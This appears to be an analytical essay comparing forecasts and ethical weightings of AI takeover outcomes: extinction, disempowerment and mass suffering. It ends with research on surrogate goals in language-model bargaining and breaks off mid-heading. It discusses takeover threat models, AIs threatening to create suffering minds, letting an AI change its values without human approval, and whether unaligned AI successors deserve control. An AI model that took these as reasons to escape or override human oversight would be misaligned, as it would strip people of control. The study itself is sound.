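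Levin's 89% also depends on what he counts as a takeover. If a takeover happens in exactly the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, and about half of humanity dies in the intermediate cases, the expected share of humanity killed in a takeover is 33 out of 37, or 89%. The figure seems to imply that an AI would almost never take power while killing hardly anyone. If bloodless takeovers accounted for 20 of the 63 percentage points with few deaths, the expected share would drop to 33 out of 57, or 58%, close to Greenblatt's estimate. Levin and Greenblatt may disagree less about how deadly a violent takeover would be than about whether a peaceful one is possible.

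### Forecasts that do not assume a takeover

Nesov puts extinction at 15–30% and gives about 90% of the remaining probability to permanent disempowerment. That makes disempowerment 63–77% likely and leaves only 7–9% for a future in which people keep a substantial share of the universe. These estimates aren't conditional on takeover, and Nesov doesn't think the distinction matters much. His test is whether individual people end up with at least a star each, however the AIs came to own the rest.

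This makes his figures hard to compare with those of Greenblatt, who does not count it as a takeover if AIs acquire their power by trading with people and mostly keep their side of the deals. If AIs legally bought nearly everything and people lived well on the proceeds, Nesov would call that permanent disempowerment, while many other forecasters would call it a success.

Christiano published a set of estimates in 2023 that keep takeover, mass death and a spoiled future apart. They cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and they are not conditional on takeover:

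- **AI takeover:** 22%, made up of 15% for AIs that people build and 7% for even smarter AIs that those AIs go on to build.
- **Death of most people:** 20%, made up of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes during the same period, such as a more destructive war.
- **A permanently spoiled future:** 46%, made up of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

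The last 15% is the closest that any of these forecasters comes to a number for a distorted future that people bring about themselves.

Of Christiano's 46%, 20 percentage points are for outcomes in which most people die, and 26 are for outcomes in which most survive. His estimates imply that about half of AI takeovers kill most people, though the share could be higher because his 11% for such takeovers counts only deaths within ten years. By "most" he means more than half, so his probability of literal extinction must be below 20% unless he expects no survivors whenever most people die.

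The gap between 20 and 26 doesn't mean much. Christiano says he might give 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next, and advises readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. One researcher who replied with similar estimates thought the resemblance mostly showed how little information such numbers contain. That researcher also assigned 33% to outcomes that wouldn't fit any of the usual categories.

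| Forecaster | Assumes a takeover? | Extinction | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Yes | 25% | 75% that some people survive |
| Levin | No | 29%, including a few captive survivors | 8% that between 1% and 99% of people die; 63% that fewer than 1% do |
| Nesov | No | 15–30% | 63–77% permanent disempowerment |
| Christiano | No | No separate figure; 20% that most people die | 26% for a spoiled future in which most people live |

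Greenblatt's 25% estimate for extinction is conditional on a takeover. Multiplying it by Christiano's 22% estimate for takeover gives a 5.5% overall chance that people go extinct in this way. The chance of a takeover that leaves somebody alive is then 16.5%.

Greenblatt, Nesov and Christiano think people are more likely to survive in a bad future than to go extinct, but Levin does not. This is some evidence against the claim that extinction is the most likely failure. But all four have taken part in the same online discussions, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views separately.

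### What a merged question hides

Surveys cover far more people, but the best-known one can't settle how likely each outcome is, because its question combined extinction with disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%.

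Suppose three researchers all answer 5%, but the first is worried only about extinction, the second only about disempowerment, and the third about both equally. Their answers don't show that they disagree about which outcome is more likely. Surveying thousands more researchers would make the median more precise, but it still wouldn't reveal this disagreement.

The wording also lets respondents decide how bad disempowerment has to be to count. Nesov could answer about 92% if he counted his comfortable reserve as severe disempowerment, or 15–30% if he didn't. The merged question is a reasonable way to measure how worried researchers are about the worst outcomes combined, but it can't show whether they expect people to die or to lose power.

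AI Impacts did vary the question in other ways. Some researchers saw a version limited to the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. Others gave the probability that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, and their median was 10%. That median should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause either outcome. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result shows that even a large survey can be off by a factor of two.

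An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives means of 14–19% for the three versions of the question, much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. It also mentions a related study in which wording had a more extreme effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and those who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave much lower numbers.

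Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so some critics suspect that worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts reasonably answers in its *FAQ* on its methods (2025) that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that the median was still 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman AI. The survey's age is a greater weakness. AI Impacts ran it again in 2024 but had not released the results by the end of October 2025, so the published answers predate most of the recent progress in AI.

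Later surveys have repeated the merged question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the median member of a Harvard audience chose the 40–60% range before the event. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25% for the same pair of outcomes before 2100. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so its members were probably more worried than most people. They may have expected more deaths than the researchers did, more disempowerment, or both.

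### Catastrophe without extinction

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants separately estimated the chances of two outcomes that people often confuse. One was that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the other was that it would cause human extinction. The participants included 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier prediction contests, as well as experts on AI and other dangers.

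Grace and colleagues report median probabilities of extinction by 2100 of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The medians for catastrophe were 2.13% and 12%. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians suggests that superforecasters expected about one AI catastrophe in six to end in extinction, and AI experts about one in four. This is only a rough guide, because the median answers to two questions can come from different people. The tournament also counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction, so the chance that every human dies should be slightly lower.

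Both groups therefore thought that AI was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. Neither question covers disempowerment, however, so an AI takeover that killed 5% of people would not count as either outcome.

The same is true of a newer panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers forecasts collected in May and June by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, as the tournament defined it, at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, which is much closer to what a takeover would require. Under that scenario, the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian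 by 2040. This is somewhat relevant to the danger of a small group using obedient AI to rule everyone else, but a country that becomes authoritarian may later recover.

Forecasters' records so far don't show whose estimates deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looked at short-term tournament questions that had since been settled, and found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk.

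Estimates can also depend heavily on which outcomes are counted. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and debate. At the end, the median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. When the organizers asked about the next thousand years, and included major falls in population and very low wellbeing alongside extinction, the medians were 40% and 30%.

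Both the timescale and the list of outcomes changed, so nobody can tell from those medians how much each contributed to the convergence. Another answer suggests that timing was important. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. So even the sceptics, who thought extinction this century extremely unlikely, expected humans to lose their dominant position eventually. This wouldn't necessarily be harmful, since AIs might run the world well or on people's behalf.

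### Rival scenarios and rival meanings of doom

A survey can also ask how a catastrophe would come about. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. The researchers divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category:

- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world.
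- Several AIs learn to seek influence, and people go extinct or permanently lose all control of the future.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- AI makes a war between humans far worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other". These figures are conditional on an existential catastrophe, which includes wars and misuse as well as takeovers. The median researcher gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AIs gain control.

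Clarke and colleagues were mainly comparing causes, so their results are of little use for estimating how many people would survive. The second scenario combines extinction with loss of influence, as the AI Impacts question does, and the first could end in either. Only the third clearly describes people living on with less power. Its median probability was about the same as that of the hostile superintelligence scenario, so the results don't support the idea that researchers saw that classic scenario as the main danger. But the researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more, and their median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

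In December 2025 David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes, surveyed people on what they mean by "doom". He ranked possible futures by severity and asked respondents to choose the mildest one they would still call doom. The more severe futures included mass suffering, extinction and a thousand people living forever in a space station. In a milder one, an AI took control without bloodshed and stopped people from settling space, but human welfare rose quickly. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

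Denkenberger also asked for separate probabilities, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence. The median was 15% both for mass loss of life and for disempowerment without it. Hardly anyone else has asked a group to compare these two possibilities directly, but the tie means very little because only 12 people answered the first question and no more than seven answered the second.

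The poll is more useful for showing how definitions affect the numbers. One participant gave a 15% chance of mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without it. That person's probability of doom is 15% under the definition most respondents preferred, and 75% if disempowerment counts. This 60-point difference is larger than many of the disagreements people have about AI itself.

### Almost no numbers for suffering

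None of the forecasts or surveys above gives a probability for suffering on a vast scale. Denkenberger's ladder included it, but he didn't ask how likely it was. The nearest figure is Greenblatt's 8% chance that AIs which have taken over would actively want to kill many people or do something equivalent. He says such AIs might create futures somewhat worse than nothing, but expects these to be much less bad than a universe designed for suffering. He gives no separate probability for either.

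The lack of estimates isn't evidence that the probability is low. Most surveys don't include the question, and answering it requires combining several other guesses. For example, somebody might multiply Christiano's 22% for takeover by a 50% chance that computer programs can suffer and a 10% chance that the AI would then run enough suffering programs to exceed all the suffering in history. The result is 1.1%, but the last two numbers are made up. Changing them to 90% and 50% gives about 10%, while changing them to 5% and 1% gives about one in 9,000. Forecasters who are good at predicting elections or technology have no special ability to narrow that range.

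## Which outcome matters most under different ethical views?

People who agreed on all the probabilities could still disagree about which outcome matters most, because they value different things. The weight of an outcome is its probability multiplied by how much worse it is than a good future:

weight = probability × (value of a good future − value of the outcome).

Suppose, for illustration, that unaligned AIs have taken over, and that there is a 25% chance they kill everyone, a 74% chance people live on in comfort without power, and a 1% chance the AIs create vast suffering. Let the loss from extinction be 1.

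If only the lives of people alive today count, and disempowerment is a tenth as bad as extinction, extinction has a weight of 0.25 and disempowerment 0.074. If long-run value counts instead, and both outcomes lose nearly all of it, disempowerment has a weight of 0.74 and extinction 0.25. Disempowerment has the greater weight whenever it is more than about a third as bad as extinction.

Suffering outweighs extinction if it is more than 25 times as bad. On the long-run view, it has to be more than 74 times as bad to outweigh disempowerment too. These multiples compare how far each outcome falls short of a good future. If a good future scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a future 25 times as bad as extinction scores −2,400.

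### Counting only people who will exist anyway

According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Many people who hold such views also think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Extinction is then terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the lives that never begin add nothing to the loss, since the people who would have lived them never exist to be harmed.

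In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only present lives count, the second war is worse by 80 million deaths, or about 1%. Parfit thought it was many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) reasons mainly from the interests of people alive today. He favours faster AI development largely because he expects it to bring them better medicine and much greater wealth. He adds that, in his experience, people rarely ask about effects over billions of years outside debates about AI.

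Even on this view, the ranking depends on what people want from their lives. Someone who mainly wanted good health and a long life might find a comfortable reserve hardly worse than a good future. Someone who considered permanent rule by AIs half as bad as death would give disempowerment a weight of 0.37, which is higher than the weight for extinction.

The result also depends on the assumption that survivors live comfortably. Greenblatt expects takeovers that leave survivors to kill about 35% of people on average. If the survivors' loss is still a tenth as bad as death, disempowerment is about 0.42 times as bad as extinction (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.1), and its weight rises to 0.31. Extinction therefore matters most on this view only if most takeovers with survivors are fairly gentle.

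Person-affecting views are harder to apply to later generations. A takeover would change who met whom and when they had children, so before long everyone born under AI rule would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, AI rule can't be worse for these people than a good future in which they were never born. This is one reason it is hard to say what such views imply about the far future, and Greaves notes that their implications for extinction itself are unclear.

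Many people add an asymmetry: creating a happy person is not good, but creating a miserable one is bad. On this view, outcomes with vast suffering matter far more than the others. Just 10^16 suffering minds, one in a billion of those a single star might support, would be 1.25 million for every person now alive. If each of those lives were as bad as one present death, a 1% chance of this outcome would have 12,500 times the weight of everyone now alive dying.

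### Adding up all future welfare

Totalism ranks outcomes by the sum of the lifetime welfare of every being who ever lives. On this view, extinction is enormously bad, mostly because of the lives that never begin. Comfortable disempowerment is almost as bad, because one inhabited planet adds so little to the total. In the example, disempowerment matters about three times as much as extinction.

Totalism has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose a totalist could either ensure that the AIs never killed anyone, turning the whole 25% chance of extinction into comfortable disempowerment in which humanity got only one star, or raise the chance of a good future by one in a million. The totalist would choose the second. Most people would find this appalling, and it is a good reason to doubt that total welfare is all that matters.

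Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises a different objection. It compares a future of varied, excellent lives with one in which the same number of people all live identical copies of the single best life. Most people would much prefer the first, but a totalist has to call the second at least as good. According to the essay, this implication has come to trouble William MacAskill. Caring about variety as well as welfare still doesn't make extinction the outcome that matters most, because comfortable disempowerment would lose nearly all the possible variety.

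### Putting suffering first

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor defend giving special priority to reducing suffering. They express how strong this priority is as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Suppose the vast-suffering outcome contains as much suffering as a good future contains happiness, and the other outcomes contain neither. Compared with the good future, vast suffering is then twice as bad as extinction at an exchange rate of 1, and 101 times as bad at a rate of 100.

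| What counts | Extinction (25%) | Comfortable disempowerment (74%) | Vast suffering (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 0.25 | 0.074 | 0.01, if it is as bad for them as death |
| All welfare, at an exchange rate of 1 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| All welfare, at an exchange rate of 100 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.01 |

Suffering matters more than extinction once the exchange rate exceeds 24, and more than disempowerment once it exceeds 73. Nobody knows how to measure the correct rate, and thoughtful people disagree about it by far more than the difference between these two numbers.

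A high exchange rate can also change what counts as a good future. If a flourishing civilization contained one unit of suffering for every 50 units of happiness, someone with a rate of 100 would consider it worse than an empty universe and would not regard quiet extinction as a loss. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, where the tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate. Some prominent effective altruists told them they expected a ratio of a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor think is far too high. Other writers doubt that any amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering.

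However, extinction caused by AI would not usually leave the universe empty, because the AI would remain and might run programs that suffer. Someone who would welcome a universe without minds therefore has no particular reason to welcome an AI that kills everyone.

A person who is unsure which view is right can't simply average the weights in the table, because the views measure different things. If the common unit is one life, totalism counts so many future lives that even a 1% chance that it is correct would settle the ranking. One alternative is to imagine a parliament where each view has delegates in proportion to its plausibility, and the delegates bargain with each other. Althaus and Gloor think preventing suffering would get many votes there. This seems better than letting the view with the biggest numbers decide, but the result still depends on how the delegates would bargain.

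### What should "existential catastrophe" mean?

If extinction and permanent disempowerment can be about equally bad, a useful term should cover both. Greaves proposes defining an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests "a large fraction" could reasonably mean 90%, or even 50%.

She prefers this to a definition based on lost potential, where potential means the best future still possible. Under a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling, the best future would remain possible, so by that definition humanity would have lost nothing, even though 99% of its hope would be gone. The same would be true of people on a reserve if there were a 1% chance that the AIs would one day return power to them.

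Greaves also considers counting an event as a catastrophe only if it actually leads to a great loss. Under this definition, helping a stranger across the road might be an existential catastrophe if it changed who was born and one of those people founded a permanent tyranny a century later. Using expected value avoids this, because nobody could have predicted the tyranny from the good deed.

Her definition compares the outcome with what people could previously expect, which is not necessarily very good. Suppose the future's expected value is 8% of the best possible, and some event fixes it at 5%. The event has destroyed three-eighths of the expected value, which is too little to count as a catastrophe even with a threshold of 50%, although the future will now fall 95% short of the best possible. A distorted future can therefore fail to count as a catastrophe just because nobody expected much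 better.

Suffering also complicates the definition. Greaves imagines a sadist who tortures more people this century than would otherwise live after 2200, but life then returns to normal. The loss of expected value could equal that from extinction, even though humanity recovers. Requiring permanent damage would exclude this case, but anyone who cares mostly about suffering would want to include it. Greaves uses the badness of early extinction as her benchmark for a catastrophe, and says that people who don't think extinction is very bad would need a different one.

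### Surviving and flourishing

A future can miss most of its possible value without any sudden catastrophe. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that this may be a larger problem than extinction and AI takeover combined. His model multiplies two numbers. *S*, for surviving, is the chance of getting through this century without getting stuck in a future of almost no value. *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we avoid that outcome, as a share of the best people could feasibly achieve.

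MacAskill uses 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, which he says are close to his own views. The future's expected value is then 8% of the best feasible. Removing all the danger to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general, the ratio is

*S*(1 − *F*) ÷ *F*(1 − *S*).

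In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell try other plausible values for *S* and *F*. The ratio is 1.9 if *S* is 65% and *F* is 50%, and 9,801 if *S* is 99% and *F* is 1%. MacAskill and Trammell favour a ratio of around 100, but the range is too wide for the arithmetic alone to settle much.

In this model, "surviving" means avoiding an existential catastrophe, which is an outcome that leaves the future's value within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. Nesov's comfortable reserve, with a billionth of the reachable universe, would fall well within that range. MacAskill explicitly counts both extinction and permanent disempowerment by a valueless superintelligence as "not surviving", so his figure of 36 doesn't show which of the two is worse.

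In a forum comment, MacAskill objected that people easily confuse existential risk with extinction risk, and that a 20% existential risk does not mean an 80% chance of survival. His own term can cause the same confusion. If extinction made up a quarter of the 20% in his model, humanity would have a 95% chance of staying alive.

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, his announcement of the series, MacAskill says he is leaving out obvious reasons to prevent catastrophe, such as not wanting to die or lose loved ones. His co-author Fin Moorhouse makes the related point in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the joys of a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best possible would be real, and that such a future could be wildly better than the world today, though it may sound barren.

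The model assumes that *F* is positive. But if humanity survives, there might be a 90% chance that the future is worth 20% of the best one, and a 10% chance that it contains twice as much misery as the best future contains happiness. *F* would then be slightly below zero, so improving humanity's chances of survival would make things worse. MacAskill focuses on making good futures better, but accepts that preventing mass suffering might be the top priority on some values.

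### Objections to the model

MacAskill's own main doubt is about tractability, or how much difference people could make. The ratio of 36 compares two complete solutions, and nobody can achieve either. Closing 1% of the gap in survival would raise *S* from 80% to 80.2%. A project on flourishing would do as much good by raising *F* from 10% to 10.025%, but nobody knows how to produce even that small an increase reliably.

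Preventing extinction also has natural supporters. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would kill them all. By contrast, hardly anyone would pay to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. During the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant said this difference in support could favor either goal, since preventing extinction is easier with more allies but improving humanity's values is more neglected. MacAskill agreed.

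A reader of MacAskill's announcement who works on AI alignment objected that humanity's chance of survival is much lower than the model suggests. MacAskill concedes that his argument fails if doom is very likely. But survival and flourishing are equally large problems only when *S* equals *F*. If *F* is 10%, survival is the larger problem only when the chance of survival is below 10%. At a 30% chance of survival, flourishing is still almost four times as large a problem. The objection matters much more to somebody who thinks a surviving future would achieve half its potential, because the two problems are then equal at a 50% chance of survival.

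Another dispute is whether the two factors are independent. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a flourishing score of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and a score of 1%. If people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save is worth only 1.9% on average, instead of the 10% average across both worlds.

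One reader replied that competition might reverse this pattern, because rivalry between companies and countries has driven much of human progress and also drives the risk from AI. A world under one all-powerful government might be safer but achieve less, so the dangerous worlds could be the ones most worth saving. MacAskill accepted much of the historical claim but thought its relevance to the future was very unclear. His view seems right, and it means the 1.9% figure illustrates what could happen but gives little reason to think it will.

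The deepest disagreement may be about which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the idea that likely futures are all either extremely good or close to worthless. They argue that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if that were true. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same argument, replied that most events that permanently moved humanity away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of its potential value. Those events would already count as existential catastrophes. If the reader is right, much of the work MacAskill calls flourishing is also work against existential risk.

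MacAskill says his colleagues at Forethought disagree about many things, including whether his whole perspective is "totally off-base". The model is still a persuasive argument that avoiding extinction and takeover would not be enough, but mainly for people with "fussy" views, on which very few futures are nearly ideal.

### Is a future run by unaligned AIs worthless?

MacAskill's model and the illustrative weights treat whatever an unaligned AI builds as almost worthless. That is reasonable if it builds paperclips, but the 2024 essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the paperclip maximizer is a misleading stereotype. An AI that learned from human writing might create art, friendships or happy minds without being asked to, though people often assume that an AI's goals will be random or alien unless developers make extraordinary efforts to align it.

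In 2018, Christiano called an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. On a scale from extinction at 0 to an aligned AI at 100, a good successor's future must score above 90. He tentatively guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, but said that with more thought his estimate could fall to zero or rise above 90%.

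He separates whether an AI deserves kind treatment from whether the world would be good if the AI got what it wanted, two questions that people tend to merge. A conscious AI could suffer when people mistreat it and still want to fill space with something pointless. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control to them.

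Many people think of AIs as humanity's children and expect to be happy with whatever the AIs choose. Christiano thinks it is just as accurate to compare them to companies. An automated company like PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximizing some strange goal derived from profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything. It might also be very good at seeming human, so people who doubted its worth would look heartless.

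Christiano still thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His clearest example is a civilization that evolved inside a computer simulation of Earth. Its members would have their own aims, but their history would resemble ours, and people who wanted aliens to treat them well might feel they owed it similar respect. Before giving it control, people could also test whether it would be as generous to others. Christiano regards this as a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI, but the example suggests that a future controlled by an AI can be valuable even if the AI isn't trying to do what people want.

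Several readers were unconvinced. One argued that any successor worth having must share human values to some extent, so calling it unaligned is misleading. The dispute is partly about words, because Christiano uses "aligned" for an AI that tries to do what its operators want, and a kind alien might not try to do that. Another reader thought that predicting how a simulated civilization would behave could be as hard as alignment. A third, whose ethics focus on suffering, would be content with an unaligned AI as long as it didn't create a lot more suffering.

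It is fairest to compare an AI civilization with the future people would actually create, which might also be far from ideal. If a human future would reach only 10% of its potential, replacing it with an AI civilization that reached 5% would lose half the expected value, rather than nearly all of it. The comparison depends heavily on whether unaligned AIs would be less likely than people to be conscious or to create conscious beings. One critic of the 2024 essay expected people who reflected carefully to become more altruistic, which favours a human future, but admitted that none of the considerations made a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

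Some people would reject even a happy AI civilization. Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must preserve recognizably human values, with the view that humanity should make way for a worthy successor. A consistent totalist may have to accept the second view. The economist Tyler Cowen once told the philosopher Peter Singer that he knew of no utilitarian who would side with invading aliens, even if they would be happier on Earth than people are. Singer replied that he would side with them. A commenter on MacAskill's announcement found the exchange chilling and compared siding with the aliens to supporting genocide.

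### How the answer changes the ranking

Extinction and disempowerment would both be less bad if the AI civilization that followed had some value, because an AI could build the same civilization whether or not it killed everyone first. If that civilization were worth 25% of a good future, either outcome would lose 75% of long-run value. Disempowerment would still matter about three times as much as extinction.

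The ranking can change if the deaths of people alive today also count. Suppose someone gives those deaths as much weight as the loss of the entire long-run future, and again considers comfortable disempowerment a tenth as bad as death for the people who experience it.

| Value of the AI civilization, as a share of a good future | Extinction | Comfortable disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
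| 25% | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Extinction matters most once the AI civilization is worth more than about 64% of a good future. The better the AI would use the universe, the more the comparison depends on whether it kills people. For a strict totalist, eight billion deaths are such a small part of the total that extinction would matter most only if the AI civilization were worth almost exactly as much as a good future.

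Extinction could also leave no AI behind, for example if a pandemic killed everyone and the machines failed without people to maintain them. In that case, extinction would eliminate all future value, while disempowerment would keep whatever value the AI created. Extinction would then matter most if the AI civilization was worth more than 66% of a good future, even without giving present deaths any extra weight.

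The possibility of other civilizations could shift the ranking the other way. MacAskill and Trammell think there is a roughly even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. They also think that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilization. Quiet extinction might therefore leave room for another civilization, while an expanding AI would occupy that space itself.

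Suppose aliens would on average use half of the resources that people could have reached, and would use them just as well. If a good future scores 100, extinction that leaves no AI behind then scores 50. If an AI that creates nothing of value spreads first and takes half of the aliens' share, the total falls to 25. For anyone who cares about alien lives as much as human ones, comfortable disempowerment under such an AI would therefore be worse than extinction that left no AI behind, though the surviving people would surely prefer disempowerment.

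## Does the answer change what should be done or said?

Greenblatt doubts that his own estimates should change what many people do. In his notes for Redwood Research, he writes that on typical views, someone who expects a misaligned takeover to kill 25% of humanity should act much like someone who expects it to kill 90%. He says the same of people who put the chance of extinction, given a takeover, at 10% and those who put it at 90%. In every case, any survivors would be powerless and the future would probably be much worse, so preventing a takeover is very important. Christiano takes a similar view in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and he also cares whether humanity builds a flourishing civilization.

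Suppose a project would lower the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. If takeovers kill 25% of people on average, the project saves 20 million lives in expectation. If they kill 90%, it saves 72 million. Most projects worth funding at the second figure are also worth funding at the first.

The death toll of a takeover matters more when preventing one would itself lead to deaths. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, but that 30 million of the roughly 60 million people who die that year could have lived with better medicine. Somebody who cared only about saving people alive today should support the delay if takeovers kill 90% of people, and oppose it if they kill 25%. Anyone who gives much weight to the long-run future should support it either way.

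The type of outcome can also affect which project to choose. Greenblatt points out that some work could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts, such as an engineered pandemic, even if AIs eventually took over. Better defences against disease would save lives in that case, but they wouldn't give the survivors any power. Three other proposals mainly address suffering on a vast scale.

### Making failed threats less harmful

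The first is for AIs to bargain in ways that do less damage when talks fail. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were.

One example is a surrogate goal. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob has made the agent care just as much about stopping Alice from burning $100, she can threaten to do that instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses, she burns her money and Bob's business is unharmed. Similarly, an AI facing threats to create minds in agony could adopt a goal that made a harmless threat work equally well.

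In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) apply the idea to a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each loses 9 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 point and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. The drivers may never agree on a fair settlement, because each expects the other to give way.

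The drivers can instead write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and commit to a result for each pair of answers. If both write "dare", they draw lots and crash only 5 times in 12, which reduces the average loss to 2 points each. Every other payoff also moves halfway towards 5, so 1 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 4. The extra points come from a move in which the second driver concedes completely and the first compensates them. Because all the gaps between payoffs shrink by half, the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they choose at random in the way game theory recommends, each dares one time in six in both versions, so the bargaining fails equally often but does much less harm.

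Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games at each of seven sizes, and found that allowing payments made safe improvements available substantially more often than earlier methods did. This is good evidence that such opportunities are common in abstract games, but it doesn't show that real AIs would take them. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because they had more to divide.

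DiGiovanni expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but sees several ways they could fail to. If conflict becomes less harmful, each side may demand more, much as insured people may take more risks. Developers might also rule out the option by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for this case and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. But an exception that applies only when nobody can supervise the AI would need very careful wording.

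Even a successful safe Pareto improvement might not help people much. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the say, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With the improvement, they fight for control without the device if talks fail. That could prevent the worst outcome and still leave humanity powerless or dead.

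*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. The experiments used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. A model with the right surrogate goal should give in to both equally often. Explaining the idea in a single prompt worked poorly. It worked much better to use three separate prompts to detect the money-burning threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one and answer the rewritten version. The final prompt didn't mention the substitution, so the model couldn't refuse to give in just because the original threat was harmless.

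Fine-tuning worked slightly better on the threats than the three prompts did, but it changed the model's behaviour by about 9% in other situations that involved burning money, compared with 1–5% for the prompts. The models were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. The study tested only the targets of threats, but a surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes in it and switches to the harmless threat.

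### Asking for bad behaviour during training

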